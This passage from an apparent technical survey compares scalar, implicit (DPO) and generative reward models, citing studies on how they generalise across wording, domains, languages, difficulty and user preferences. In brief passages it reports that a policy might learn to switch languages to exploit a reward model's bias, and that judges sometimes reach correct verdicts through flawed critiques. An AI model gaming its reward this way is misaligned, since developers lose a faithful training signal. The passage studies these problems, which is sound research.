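Tang and colleagues also show that $C$ is at most the product of a prompt-shift factor and a response-shift factor. Suppose that 90 per cent of the labelled prompts are about cookery and 10 per cent about programming, while the policy's prompts are split evenly. The prompt-shift factor is $\sqrt{0.5^2/0.9 + 0.5^2/0.1}$, or about 1.7. If only 1 per cent of the labelled prompts are about programming, the factor rises to about 5. A typical reward error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could then reach about 0.25 on the policy's prompts.

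Response shift multiplies this. If half of the policy's responses are now of a kind that made up 1 per cent of the reference model's, the response factor is also about 5, and the bound on the error rises to about 1.26, which guarantees nothing because rewards lie between 0 and 1. If there were no labelled programming prompts, $C$ would be infinite. The reward model might still judge programs well because of what it learned in pretraining, but this kind of theory cannot show that, because the only fact it uses about the reward model is its average error on the training distribution.

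That average error is hard to measure. Tang and colleagues note that $L_{\text{train}}$ compares the learned scores with the true reward, but preference labels show only which of two responses is better. A developer therefore usually can't calculate the bound for a real system.

The bound is still somewhat useful for deciding how to divide a compute budget between prompts and responses. More responses per prompt cannot make up for too few prompts. If every response takes the same compute, the sampling part of the bound is smallest with one response per prompt. If processing a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, four responses per prompt is best. This applies only to the accuracy of the estimated objective, and GRPO still needs a group of responses for each prompt.

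Adding more prompts and responses does not reduce the reward shift error. If the added prompts differ from the labelled ones, they increase it, so the unlabelled prompts that help in RMB-PO+ can also do harm. Tang and colleagues suggest collecting more preference data, which makes the reward model more accurate on its own distribution, and collecting it on prompts and responses closer to those of the current policy, which lowers $C$. They do not derive how many labels either remedy would take.

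## Accuracy of explicit and implicit reward models on unfamiliar data

Because error bounds don't account for what a reward model learned in pretraining, researchers also measure generalisation directly. They build explicit and implicit reward models from the same language model and preference pairs, then count how often each ranks an unseen pair correctly. Nearly all the explicit reward models in these tests are scalar.

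Comparing explicit and implicit reward models means little unless their training data match. On *RewardBench* (2024), an early public benchmark, the best model was a classifier that scored 89.0, while a DPO-trained Tulu 2 model with 70 billion parameters scored 76.1. On older preference test sets, the same two models scored 74.3 and 52.8, so the DPO model did hardly better than guessing. But the two had different base models and training data, and some of the models that did well on the older test sets had trained on the matching training sets. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from whether the reward is explicit or implicit.

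### The first matched comparison

In 2024 Yong Lin, Skyler Seto and colleagues, most of them at Apple, published *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, the first systematic comparison of explicit and implicit reward models with matched data. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena, which contain conversations labelled by people, or on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. They tested each model on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on and on five other datasets, including one of summaries and one of long answers to questions.

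On familiar data, the scalar model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate, with the scalar model ahead in 52.4 per cent of runs. On unfamiliar datasets, it was ahead in 95.2 per cent. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward was less accurate than the scalar model under shift by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The shift itself reduced the accuracy of both by far more. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set, the scalar model's accuracy fell from 76.6 to 66.3 per cent, and the implicit reward's from 76.7 to 63.5.

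When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-7B on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward was more accurate than the scalar model on held-out pairs (75.3 per cent against 71.7) but less accurate on the other datasets (66.3 against 68.3). In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments, by contrast, the scalar model was already more accurate on familiar data.

Switching datasets changes the prompts, responses and labellers at once, so some of the lost accuracy may just be disagreement between the two sets of labellers. Lin and colleagues therefore ran two narrower tests on Gemma-2B. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with the same people labelling both. For response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's validation prompts but collected new responses from two versions of Llama 3 8B, which GPT-4 labelled using the original procedure. The scalar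 model did better in both tests.

They also tested whether the difference matters for training. They used iterative DPO, which works like Swamy and colleagues' online DPO but in rounds, here with eight responses to each prompt. They ran it once with each kind of reward, using the same DPO-trained Gemma-2B as the starting point and the same fresh set of prompts. The table gives the policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

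| Reward that picks the pairs | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The implicit reward helped a little, and the scalar model helped more. However, these results come from one small model, and nearly all of the improvement came in the first round.

### A benchmark where the implicit reward wins

*RM-Bench* (2024) found the opposite when it compared scalar and DPO-trained models from the Tulu 2.5 series, pairing models trained on the same preference data. The DPO models' implicit rewards were more accurate for all four training sets. Their lead ranged from 2 percentage points with HH-RLHF (62.1 against 60.1 per cent) to 5.3 with Chatbot Arena (57.5 against 52.2).

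*RM-Bench* attributes the DPO-trained models' advantage over scalar models to the reference model, because accuracy fell sharply when the score was the policy's log-probability alone, to 47.8 per cent for the model trained on Chatbot Arena. That is good evidence that a DPO-trained model needs the reference model's log-probability subtracted from its own. A policy's raw log-probability mostly reflects how common the wording is, and the subtraction largely cancels this effect. But the drop in accuracy doesn't explain why the score after subtraction should be better than a scalar model's.

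In most of *RM-Bench*'s test pairs, the same model wrote both responses, and they differ in a planted factual error, a wrong answer or a bug. Half of the overall score comes from maths and code, while much of the training data is ordinary chat. *RM-Bench* is therefore closer to a change of task domain than most of Lin and colleagues' tests were, and later work suggests that this matters.

### Whether ranking suffers because writing is hard

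Implicit rewards rank unfamiliar responses less accurately than explicit ones, possibly because judging a response is easier than writing one. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues for this view and reports that the DPO objective takes more model capacity to fit.

Razin and colleagues prove that a language model's implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one even if the model is very unlikely to generate a correct response. The reward can do this by a margin of $\delta$ even if the total probability of generating a correct response has grown by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$ since the start of training. Any positive margin is enough for perfect accuracy, so this factor can be small. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.1, it is about 2.7. If the reference model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of generating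 a correct response, the trained model's implicit reward could rank every response correctly while the model still had less than a three-in-a-trillion chance of generating a correct one.

Their graph experiment shows this in practice. Checking a proposed Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through every point in a graph, is easy, but computer scientists believe that finding one is much harder in general. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 pairs, each with a ten-point graph, one valid cycle and one ordering of the points that was not a cycle. On new graphs, the implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the scalar model (0.993 versus 0.980), but the DPO-trained model could not write a valid cycle even for graphs it had trained on.

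The task is artificial, and the test graphs came from the same generator as the training graphs, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar data. It also does not refute Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis about policies. Razin and colleagues accept that the gap between writing and judging may explain why RLHF often produces better policies than DPO. They deny only that it explains the difference in ranking accuracy.

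### Why an implicit reward follows particular tokens

Their own explanation starts from the formulas for the two rewards. The implicit reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the scalar model's score is

$$r_{\text{scalar}}(x,y) = \langle u,\, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

Here $h_{x,y}$ is the final hidden state and $u$ is the linear layer's weight vector. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions.

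Razin and colleagues ask what one training step on one preference pair does to the score of some other response, $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$, that is not in the data. To keep the algebra manageable they freeze the hidden states, so that only the final layer learns. For the scalar model, the score changes by

$$\Delta r_{\text{scalar}}(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_c} - h_{x,y_r} \rangle$$

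where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model currently ranks the training pair wrongly. The new response gains if its hidden state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Its actual words appear nowhere in the formula. Since a pretrained network's hidden states encode much of a text's meaning, a good answer in different words should gain too.

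The implicit reward depends on the language model's output layer, which has a separate row of weights for each token. The change in score is now a sum over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in the training responses. Each term is a dot product of hidden states multiplied by a coefficient. For a token $a$ in the new response and a token $b$ in the chosen one, the coefficient is

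$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - p(a) - q(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

Here $p$ is the model's next-token distribution where $b$ occurs, and $q$ is its next-token distribution where $a$ occurs. The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that at both points the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and "certainly" 0.4, with the rest spread thinly over other tokens. If both responses use "yes", the coefficient is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.41$, and the new response's score rises along with the chosen one's. If the chosen response has "yes" and the new one has "certainly", the coefficient is $0 - 0.4 - 0.5 + 0.41 = -0.49$. Training the model to favour "yes" then lowers the score of "certainly", even though the two words mean the same thing, because raising the probability of one takes probability from the other.

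Razin and colleagues prove an extreme case for single-token responses. If the test tokens never occurred as responses in training, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50 per cent however long training lasts, because no training pair changes those tokens' rows of weights. A scalar model uses one set of weights for all responses, so it eventually ranks correctly any new pair that the widest-margin dividing line between chosen and rejected hidden states would rank correctly.

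*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* also attributes the problem to token-level probabilities, particularly with large vocabularies that contain many rare tokens. It proposes removing the log-softmax, the step that turns the network's raw token scores into log-probabilities, and reports that this improves the implicit reward. In Razin and colleagues' simplified setting, this would remove the competition between "yes" and "certainly", but training on one word still would not raise the other's score, since each would have its own weights.

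Freezing the hidden states is a big simplification, so Razin and colleagues next trained whole networks on a very small problem. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Chosen responses agreed, in phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes", and rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: never". Both kinds of reward ranked these perfectly. The researchers then tested paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The scalar models' accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, but that of the implicit rewards fell to about 2 per cent. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so the implicit rewards ranked almost all the new pairs the wrong way round, as negative coefficients would predict. This is close to a worst case, though, because the training data had only eight phrases and the models made 50 passes through it.

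### New wording and new domains

In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues trained each of six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, three times with different random seeds. They tested the trained models on held-out pairs, on the same pairs after GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the responses, and on maths and code. Each row below covers 18 comparisons, and accuracies within 1 percentage point of each other count as a tie.

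| Test set | Scalar accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Scalar wins | Ties | Implicit wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2% | 64.6% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| In French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 72.2% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| In Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0% |
| *RewardBench* maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | 22.2% | 0% | 77.8% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 38.9% | 22.2% | 38.9% |
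| *RewardBench* code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0% | 27.8% | 72.2% |

The scalar reward models were more accurate than the implicit rewards when the wording changed, but equally or less accurate when the domain changed. The result for domain changes contradicts the common claim that separate reward models generalise better. On *RewardBench*'s maths pairs, the scalar models were barely better than guessing, while the implicit rewards got almost three quarters right.

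Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both rewards by almost the same amount, 6.5 points for the scalar model and 6.7 for the implicit reward. Translation lowered it by about 10 points for the scalar model and about 3 for the implicit reward, though the implicit reward started from a lower accuracy. In this experiment, the scalar model was more accurate on new wording mainly because it was more accurate to begin with. Razin and colleagues reply that a held-out response is itself new wording for familiar kinds of content, so the token account also explains the scalar model's initial lead. That is plausible, but Lin and colleagues, who used far more training pairs, found no such lead on familiar data. Shi and colleagues found that a separate reward model's advantage was clearest when labels were scarce, and this experiment used only 2,000 pairs.

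Training on maths gives cleaner evidence for the token account. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, both reward models were 97 per cent accurate on held-out problems. On RewardBench's maths pairs, which Razin and colleagues treat as a change of wording because the domain is the same, the scalar model was 98.8 per cent accurate and the implicit reward model 51.5 per cent.

The same models again showed the reverse on code, where the implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit one, by 74.0 to 60.4 per cent. Their results on chat are of little use for comparing the two, because both rewards scored between 43 and 49 per cent on every version of UltraFeedback. Evidently, neither learned to judge chat responses from training on a thousand maths problems.

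Razin and colleagues don't explain why implicit rewards do well on new domains. One possibility, which they did not test, is that sensitivity to particular tokens sometimes helps. According to *RewardBench*, many of its code pairs differ by only one or two tokens. A scalar model may give two such programs nearly the same hidden state, whereas an implicit reward depends directly on the probabilities of the tokens that differ.

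The advantage on new domains isn't consistent, either. Lin and colleagues also tested their Gemma-2B models on *RewardBench*'s reasoning section, which consists of maths and code:

| Training data | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 70.3% | 65.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 83.0% | 71.7% |

The last row conflicts with Razin and colleagues' results, which also came from training on UltraFeedback. The biggest known difference is that Lin and colleagues used roughly 100,000 examples, while Razin and colleagues used about 2,000. A scalar model has to learn its linear layer from scratch, and perhaps 2,000 chat comparisons teach it too little that applies to code. If so, the implicit reward's advantage on new domains might shrink as developers collect more labels. But the advantage persisted in the Chatbot Arena row, where the training data was about 22,000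 conversations.

### Other explanations and later evidence

Razin and colleagues tested two further explanations on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first was that an implicit reward might be less accurate because it also depends on the hidden states partway through a response, while a scalar model reads only the final one. To test this, they built a scalar model that averaged the hidden states over the whole response. The second was that the reference model might be responsible, so they built an implicit reward without one. In both tests, the scalar model was still more accurate on new wording, and the implicit reward was still at least as accurate on new domains. This pattern persisted when they changed the learning rate and $\beta$.

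The pattern also held for a simple generative reward model, which uses the probability of the token "Yes" as its score. After training on the same UltraFeedback pairs, its accuracy averaged 66.6 per cent on the paraphrased and translated responses, compared with 60.2 for the implicit reward, and 61.6 per cent on maths and code, compared with 72.0. Both scores come from token probabilities, but the generative model takes the response only as input and always uses the probability of the same token. The pattern therefore seems to depend on whether the score is computed from the probabilities of the response's own tokens.

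Scalar models separated the two responses in a pair by a wider margin, relative to the overall spread of their scores, on every kind of test set, including maths and code, where they were less accurate. Razin's research on reward variance showed that wider gaps give reinforcement learning a stronger signal, so a scalar model could be more useful for training even in a domain where it ranks responses less accurately.

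Razin and colleagues' paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. No direct replication has settled the disagreement over maths and code. The closest comparison, in *RMGAP*, tests diverse user preferences instead. A Tulu 3 reward model ranked 62.7 per cent of pairs correctly, and its DPO-trained counterpart ranked 55.4 per cent correctly.

In slides for a talk, Razin and colleagues say their results shed light on why a separate reward model with reinforcement learning often does much better than DPO. That claim goes beyond their experiments, which measured how well the rewards rank responses, not how well the resulting policies write. Worse ranking doesn't always mean worse responses. If training on "yes" makes a policy less likely to say "certainly", the ranking gets worse, but the user still gets a correct answer. The policy gets worse only if the lost probability goes to bad responses,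 and testing this requires training policies both ways and comparing what they write.

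## Transfer across tasks, languages, difficulty and user preferences

Developers cannot collect preference pairs for every subject, language, level of difficulty and type of user. A separate reward model is more valuable if developers can train it on cheap labels and then use it where labels are scarce. Researchers have tested several kinds of transfer, and the results vary widely.

### New subjects and larger datasets

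Razin and colleagues' scalar models did no better than guessing on chat after training on a thousand pairs of maths solutions. But a reward model can learn to judge chat from maths data. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, built preference pairs from votes on public forums. Each pair has two answers to the same post, and the one with more net upvotes counts as chosen. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B as a scalar reward model on 800,000 pairs from each forum, and trained another on Stack Exchange's maths board alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

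| Training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, all boards | 84.4 | 72.5 | 62.8 |
| Stack Exchange, maths only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 62.9 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 60.7 | 55.1 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

The maths board was about as useful as the whole of Stack Exchange. RewardBench and RM-Bench include maths problems, so the fairest test of transfer is the last column, which uses people's votes on chatbot conversations. Razin and colleagues' maths pairs set correct solutions against incorrect ones. People who vote on a forum probably also reward clear and complete explanations, which matter in any subject. This difference could explain why the two experiments disagree, but nobody has tested it directly.

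Wang and colleagues then trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. As training went on, they measured the Bradley-Terry loss on outside test sets, where a lower loss means better predictions. More data helped with some kinds of judgement and not with others:

| Kind of judgement | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and off-topic or incomplete answers | Loss fell steadily at every model size |
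| Recognising correct answers in maths, code, science and instruction following | The 72B model improved throughout; the 7B model improved slightly on two test sets and got worse on some harder ones; the 1.5B model improved on none |
| Predicting the preferences of Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Loss soon stopped falling and sometimes rose |

The last row is a serious limitation, because developers use learned reward models largely for qualities that have no correct answer.

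Wang and colleagues suspect that style is partly responsible. Early in training, their model correctly ranked 82 per cent of the validation pairs in which the chosen answer was longer, but only 57 per cent of those in which it was shorter. More data raised accuracy on the second group, so the model came to depend less on length. GPT-4 and many Chatbot Arena users favour long, heavily formatted answers, so a reward model that stops favouring such answers will disagree with these judges more often.

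Once the results were corrected for length and formatting, the 72B model did better than the 7B model except on GPT-4's labels, but more training pairs still did not help. The correction hardly changed the flat results on the trained annotators' ratings, so style can't explain those either. Wang and colleagues leave the cause open.

Forum training also provides a better starting point for ordinary preference training, mostly when labels are few. With 7,000 labelled pairs, it raised the 72B model's accuracy on RM-Bench's code section from 60.8 to 69.3 per cent. With 800,000 pairs, it raised code accuracy from 72.2 to 73.5 per cent, and maths accuracy fell slightly.

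### Other languages

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models on human labels in one language and used them to improve policies in another. They tested summarisation in six languages and chat in three. The underlying language models were multilingual, so their pretraining data included plenty of text in the second language, but the reward models were trained without preference labels in that language.

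The researchers used each reward model for best-of-n sampling and, with summaries, for PPO. Human judges then compared the results with responses from the fine-tuned model before any use of the reward model, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement. These are the win rates for summaries after PPO:

| Language of the reward model's labels | English summaries | Spanish summaries |
|---|---|---|
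| English | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| Spanish | 58.7% | 62.7% |
| German | 64.4% | 64.2% |
| Russian | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| Turkish | 63.3% | 64.9% |
| Vietnamese | 66.2% | 64.7% |

Every foreign-language reward model helped, and in each column four of the five did better than the reward model trained in the policy's own language. Each win rate comes from about 250 comparisons, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance, but transfer clearly did little harm here.

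Transfer was less consistent in the other tests. A Spanish reward model improved English chat (a 71.4 per cent win rate), but an English one hardly improved Spanish chat (52.0 per cent). When the language model PaLM-2-L judged best-of-n summaries, Russian and Vietnamese reward models made German and English summaries slightly worse, with win rates of 46.5 to 48.2 per cent.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a foreign-language reward model can do better because it is harder to exploit. If an English reward model has learned to favour certain English words, an English policy can learn to use them, but a Spanish policy rarely produces them. Their evidence is weak. A formula that only counted words predicted the reward models' scores slightly better in the language of their training labels than in other languages (an $R^2$ of 0.65 against 0.63). Reward models trained on machine-translated labels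 also did slightly worse than those trained on untranslated foreign-language labels (an average win rate of 57.5 against 58.8 per cent), but translation errors could explain the difference.

Ranking accuracy was a poor guide to which reward models would help. The Russian chat reward model ranked only 56.6 per cent of English pairs correctly, whereas always choosing the longer reply would have scored 66.1 per cent. Best-of-n sampling with this model still improved English chat slightly, as judged by PaLM-2-L. For summaries, a source language's rank by accuracy barely predicted its rank by win rate.

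All six languages are fairly well represented in pretraining data, and Wu and colleagues expect less transfer on tasks that depend on culture. Wijaya and Winata (2025) later reported in *mR3* that language models used as judges generalise poorly outside English. They trained a reasoning reward model on 72 languages, and it outperformed GPT-OSS-120B on multilingual benchmarks despite being up to nine times smaller. Human annotators also preferred its reasoning in some very low-resource languages absent from its training data. *CroCo* (2026) reports that the scalar reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B beat earlier baselines on a benchmark translated into 23 languages.

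A reward model can rank responses accurately in every language and still score some languages higher than others. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts and responses in 23 languages to four scalar reward models and four prompted judges. The evaluators usually ranked pairs correctly in all the languages, often more than 90 per cent of the time, but they gave higher scores to responses in languages with less text on the web.

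Differences in scores between languages matter when a developer accepts every response above a fixed score. With the cut-off at the median, acceptance rates differed between languages by up to about 43 percentage points. On safety prompts, one Skywork reward model ranked 93 per cent of English pairs and 87 per cent of Ukrainian pairs correctly, yet 23 per cent of the English responses and 67 per cent of the Ukrainian ones scored above the cut-off. One bad answer to a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

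The reward models tended to give higher scores to text that their underlying language models gave a lower probability, but Zhou and colleagues found that this accounts for only part of the difference. The larger judges GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B had the same bias, and their acceptance rates still differed by 14 to 33 points.

A bonus for Ukrainian does no harm in GRPO if it applies equally to every response to a prompt, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. But Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy that can choose which language to answer in might learn to switch languages for a higher score. Their main tests translated each prompt and response together, so the tests provide little evidence about how a reward model scores an answer in a language other than the prompt's.

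### From easy problems to hard ones

As language models improve, people may no longer be able to label the models' hardest work. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether labels on easy problems would be enough to train models for hard ones. They used MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. They trained both the policy and the reward model, which scored each step of a solution, only on easy problems. Leading models now solve nearly all of MATH, so the experiment is useful today as evidence about transfer.

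The reward model was most useful for choosing among sampled solutions. In weighted voting, each solution counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the reward model's score. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5 per cent on a 500-problem test using this method with 1,024 samples per problem, while plain majority voting with 256 samples reached at most 46.0 per cent. Weighted voting also did better when Sun and colleagues used equal numbers of samples, and its advantage was larger on the hard problems.

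The reinforcement learning results are weaker than they first appear. Sun and colleagues emphasise that a 7B model trained with labels on easy problems scored 34.0 per cent overall, slightly above the previous best result of 33.0, which used labels at all levels. Their runs with human step labels show where the improvement came from:

| Training of the 7B policy | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
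| Supervised fine-tuning on easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Then PPO on easy problems, rewarding correct final answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| Or PPO on all problems, adding the reward model's step scores | 45.4% | 14.9% |

The test contains about 260 hard problems, so the rise from 14.1 to 14.9 per cent means two more correct answers. The corresponding runs with automatically generated step labels also differed by two correct answers on hard problems. Most of the improvement was on easy problems, where labels were already available. Adding hard problems to the training prompts for iterative DPO lowered accuracy on levels 4 and 5 from 16.0 to 10.7 per cent.

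The approach also helped with code. Sun and colleagues trained a 34B reward model on introductory programming problems and used it to choose one of 16 programs for each harder problem. On interview-level problems, 10.7 per cent of the chosen programs passed every test, compared with 6.0 per cent when the policy wrote a single program by always taking its most likely next token. On competition problems, the figure rose from 1 to 3 out of 100.

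These results are good evidence that a reward model can help select answers to problems somewhat harder than those in its training data, but much weaker evidence that it can train a policy to solve them. Both domains have checkable answers, so the results provide little evidence about whether a reward model trained on labels for simple essays could judge difficult ones.

### Different user preferences

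*RMGAP* tests transfer to new preferences by holding the task constant and varying the preferred style. The researchers took prompts for chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and had language models write four responses to each that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure.

A language model then wrote a new prompt for each response, designed so that only that response would fit. In one example, about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse and highly formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one goes with a request for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. Two paraphrases of each new prompt test whether the reward model's ranking depends on how the user phrases the request. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses and 13,164 prompts.

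Among 24 reward model configurations, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 69.97 per cent. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general language model prompted to rank four responses at once, was the most accurate at picking the right response out of four, at 49.27 per cent. The Skywork model scored 49.16 per cent on that task, where guessing would score 25.

The Tulu 3 reward model ranked 62.68 per cent of pairs correctly, against 55.38 per cent for its DPO-trained counterpart on the same backbone. It also picked the right response out of four more often, by 39.3 to 31.1 per cent. The DPO-trained model was not far above guessing on either measure, since guessing would score 50 per cent on pairs and 25 per cent on sets of four.

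These low scores are more worrying because *RMGAP*, unlike the earlier example of chefs and home cooks, makes the preference fairly clear in each prompt. It therefore tests whether a reward model can apply a preference it has been given. Reward models would presumably do worse if they had to infer what an unfamiliar user wants.

Language models wrote all the test responses and tailored prompts, and people checked only a fifth of the sets. Some of the errors may therefore come from pairs in which the response marked correct is not clearly better. *RMGAP* did not train any policies, so it is unclear how much these ranking errors would affect the responses that users see.

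### How developers train and use generative reward models

Generative reward models might transfer further, because they can reason about an unfamiliar task before judging it. In the simplest version, the model reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and learns to write the letter of the response the labeller preferred. The loss is $-\log p(\text{correct letter})$, as in ordinary next-word training.

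Developers often use GRPO to train reward models that write a critique before the verdict. The model judges the same pair of responses several times, and each judgement earns a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, whether or not the critique is sound.

A reward model that chooses between only two verdicts can often be right for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare models' critiques with human ones. Typically, 20 to 30 per cent of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, rising to 44 per cent for one 7B reward model trained to reason. In maths, by contrast, models rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning. When training also rewarded critiques for making the same main points as a human critique, the verdicts became more accurate. These results suggest that training on verdicts alone leads some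 models to rely on shortcuts, which may fail on unfamiliar data.

The optimiser in reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, so using a generative reward model requires converting its verdict into one. One common method compares each new response with a reference response from the current policy and uses the probability of the verdict "A" as the reward. *RRC* points out that this works badly when the model writes out its reasoning first. The critique usually determines the verdict, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 and gives little indication of how much better one response is. GRAM, a generative reward model from 2025, avoids this by writing only the verdict.

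*RRC* trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 3B language model on the same preference data. The generative model ranked responses much better on two benchmarks, but most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers used the two models to train policies. According to *RRC*, the GRAM study found the same pattern.

*RRC* addresses this by comparing the policy's responses with one another and rewarding each according to how many comparisons it wins. This raised the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of the instruction-following test, from 35.8 to 41.3 per cent. A generative reward model that ranks unfamiliar responses well may therefore still provide a poor training signal if converting its verdicts into numbers loses too much information.

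### Whether generative reward models transfer further

*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a generative reward model in one domain can help or harm it in another. They trained a 7B reasoning model with GRPO on maths pairs, then repeated the training with maths and code pairs, and again with maths, code and safety pairs. The table gives its accuracy on *RewardBench*.

| Training pairs | Maths | Code | Safety |
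|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Maths | 96.4% | 91.6% | 68.9% |
| Maths and code | 94.0% | 93.4% | 68.0% |
| Maths, code and safety | 92.6% | 93.8% | 82.2% |

Training on maths improved judgements of code by almost 5 points without any code pairs, but it made judgements of safety worse. Adding safety pairs solved that problem but made judgements of maths slightly worse.

To reduce this interference, Su and colleagues trained a separate specialist for each domain, then used the specialists to train one general model. The general model writes a judgement, and training makes each token more likely if the specialist for that domain gives it a higher probability than the general model does, and less likely if the specialist gives it a lower one. This provides feedback on the whole critique, whereas GRPO rewards only the verdict.

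On the three training domains, the resulting model, called RM-OPD, was usually more accurate than one trained by GRPO on the mixed data. Su and colleagues also tested both on chat and writing, which neither had trained on:

| Test | Mixed GRPO training | RM-OPD |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, choosing between two responses | 58.1% | 61.0% |
| Creative writing, choosing the best of several | 47.0% | 52.3% |
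| Professional content, choosing the best of several | 46.0% | 52.7% |
| Creative writing, choosing between two responses | 67.7% | 65.0% |

RM-OPD did better on three of the four tests but worse on pairs of creative writing. Even on chat, it improved little on the 59.4 per cent that the same model scored before any reward training, and mixed GRPO training had lowered that score slightly. Su and colleagues did not include scalar models in these tests, so the results show that the training method affects transfer, but not whether generative models transfer better than scalar ones.

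*RMGAP* compares the two designs, and its results favour scalar models overall. Qwen3-235B matched the Skywork model's accuracy but was far less consistent. It ranked the four responses the same way for all three phrasings of a request in only 16.3 per cent of cases, compared with 58.0 per cent for the Skywork model. A 7B model given the same ranking prompt did so in 1.6 per cent of cases.

Part of the problem is that all four responses are ranked at once, which allows 24 possible orders. When Qwen3-235B scored each response separately, its consistency rose to 40.0 per cent, but its pairwise accuracy fell from 69.8 to 58.1 per cent. Such inconsistency would add noise to reinforcement learning, because two users who asked for the same thing in different words could push the policy towards different behaviour.

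### Long research reports

Generative judges do better on long documents. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, collected reports that AI research agents had written after searching the web, mostly between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. They grouped reports on the same question into sets of two, three or four, and kept only sets with similar lengths and fairly close quality scores. Here is the accuracy of some of the 19 models on the 160 pairs:

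| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 91.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | Generative | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 81.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 68.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 66.3% |
| Prometheus-7B-v2.0 | Generative | 50.3% |
| Matter-0.1-7B-boost-DPO | Implicit reward | 44.4% |

The generative format may not be the only cause of this large gap. The successful judges are general-purpose language models, most of them far larger than the scalar models. Prometheus, a 7B model built for judging, did no better than guessing. But size alone did not help the scalar models, since the 70B one was no more accurate than the 8B one.

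The labels may also favour generative judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini produced the original quality scores by applying detailed rubrics, and human experts removed only the sets where they completely disagreed. Judges similar to those two models could share their preferences as well as their ability to recognise good research.

Changing the order of the reports altered the generative judges' accuracy by up to 7 points. On pairs, they were about 25 points less accurate when they scored the reports separately than when they compared them directly. Qwen3-235B, for example, fell to 52.5 per cent, partly because the judges gave so many reports a score of 80 or 85 that the scores did not distinguish them. A developer who used such scores directly in reinforcement learning would often have almost no signal to train on.

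Liu and colleagues examined 52 cases in which at least two of three leading judges were wrong. In almost two thirds, the judges had based their decisions on qualities outside the rubric. In others, they mistook neat structure for depth, or gave credit for precise figures whose sources were missing or invented. Some judges also rejected true statements as fabricated because they lacked the relevant facts.

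## Training experiments that compare reward models with DPO

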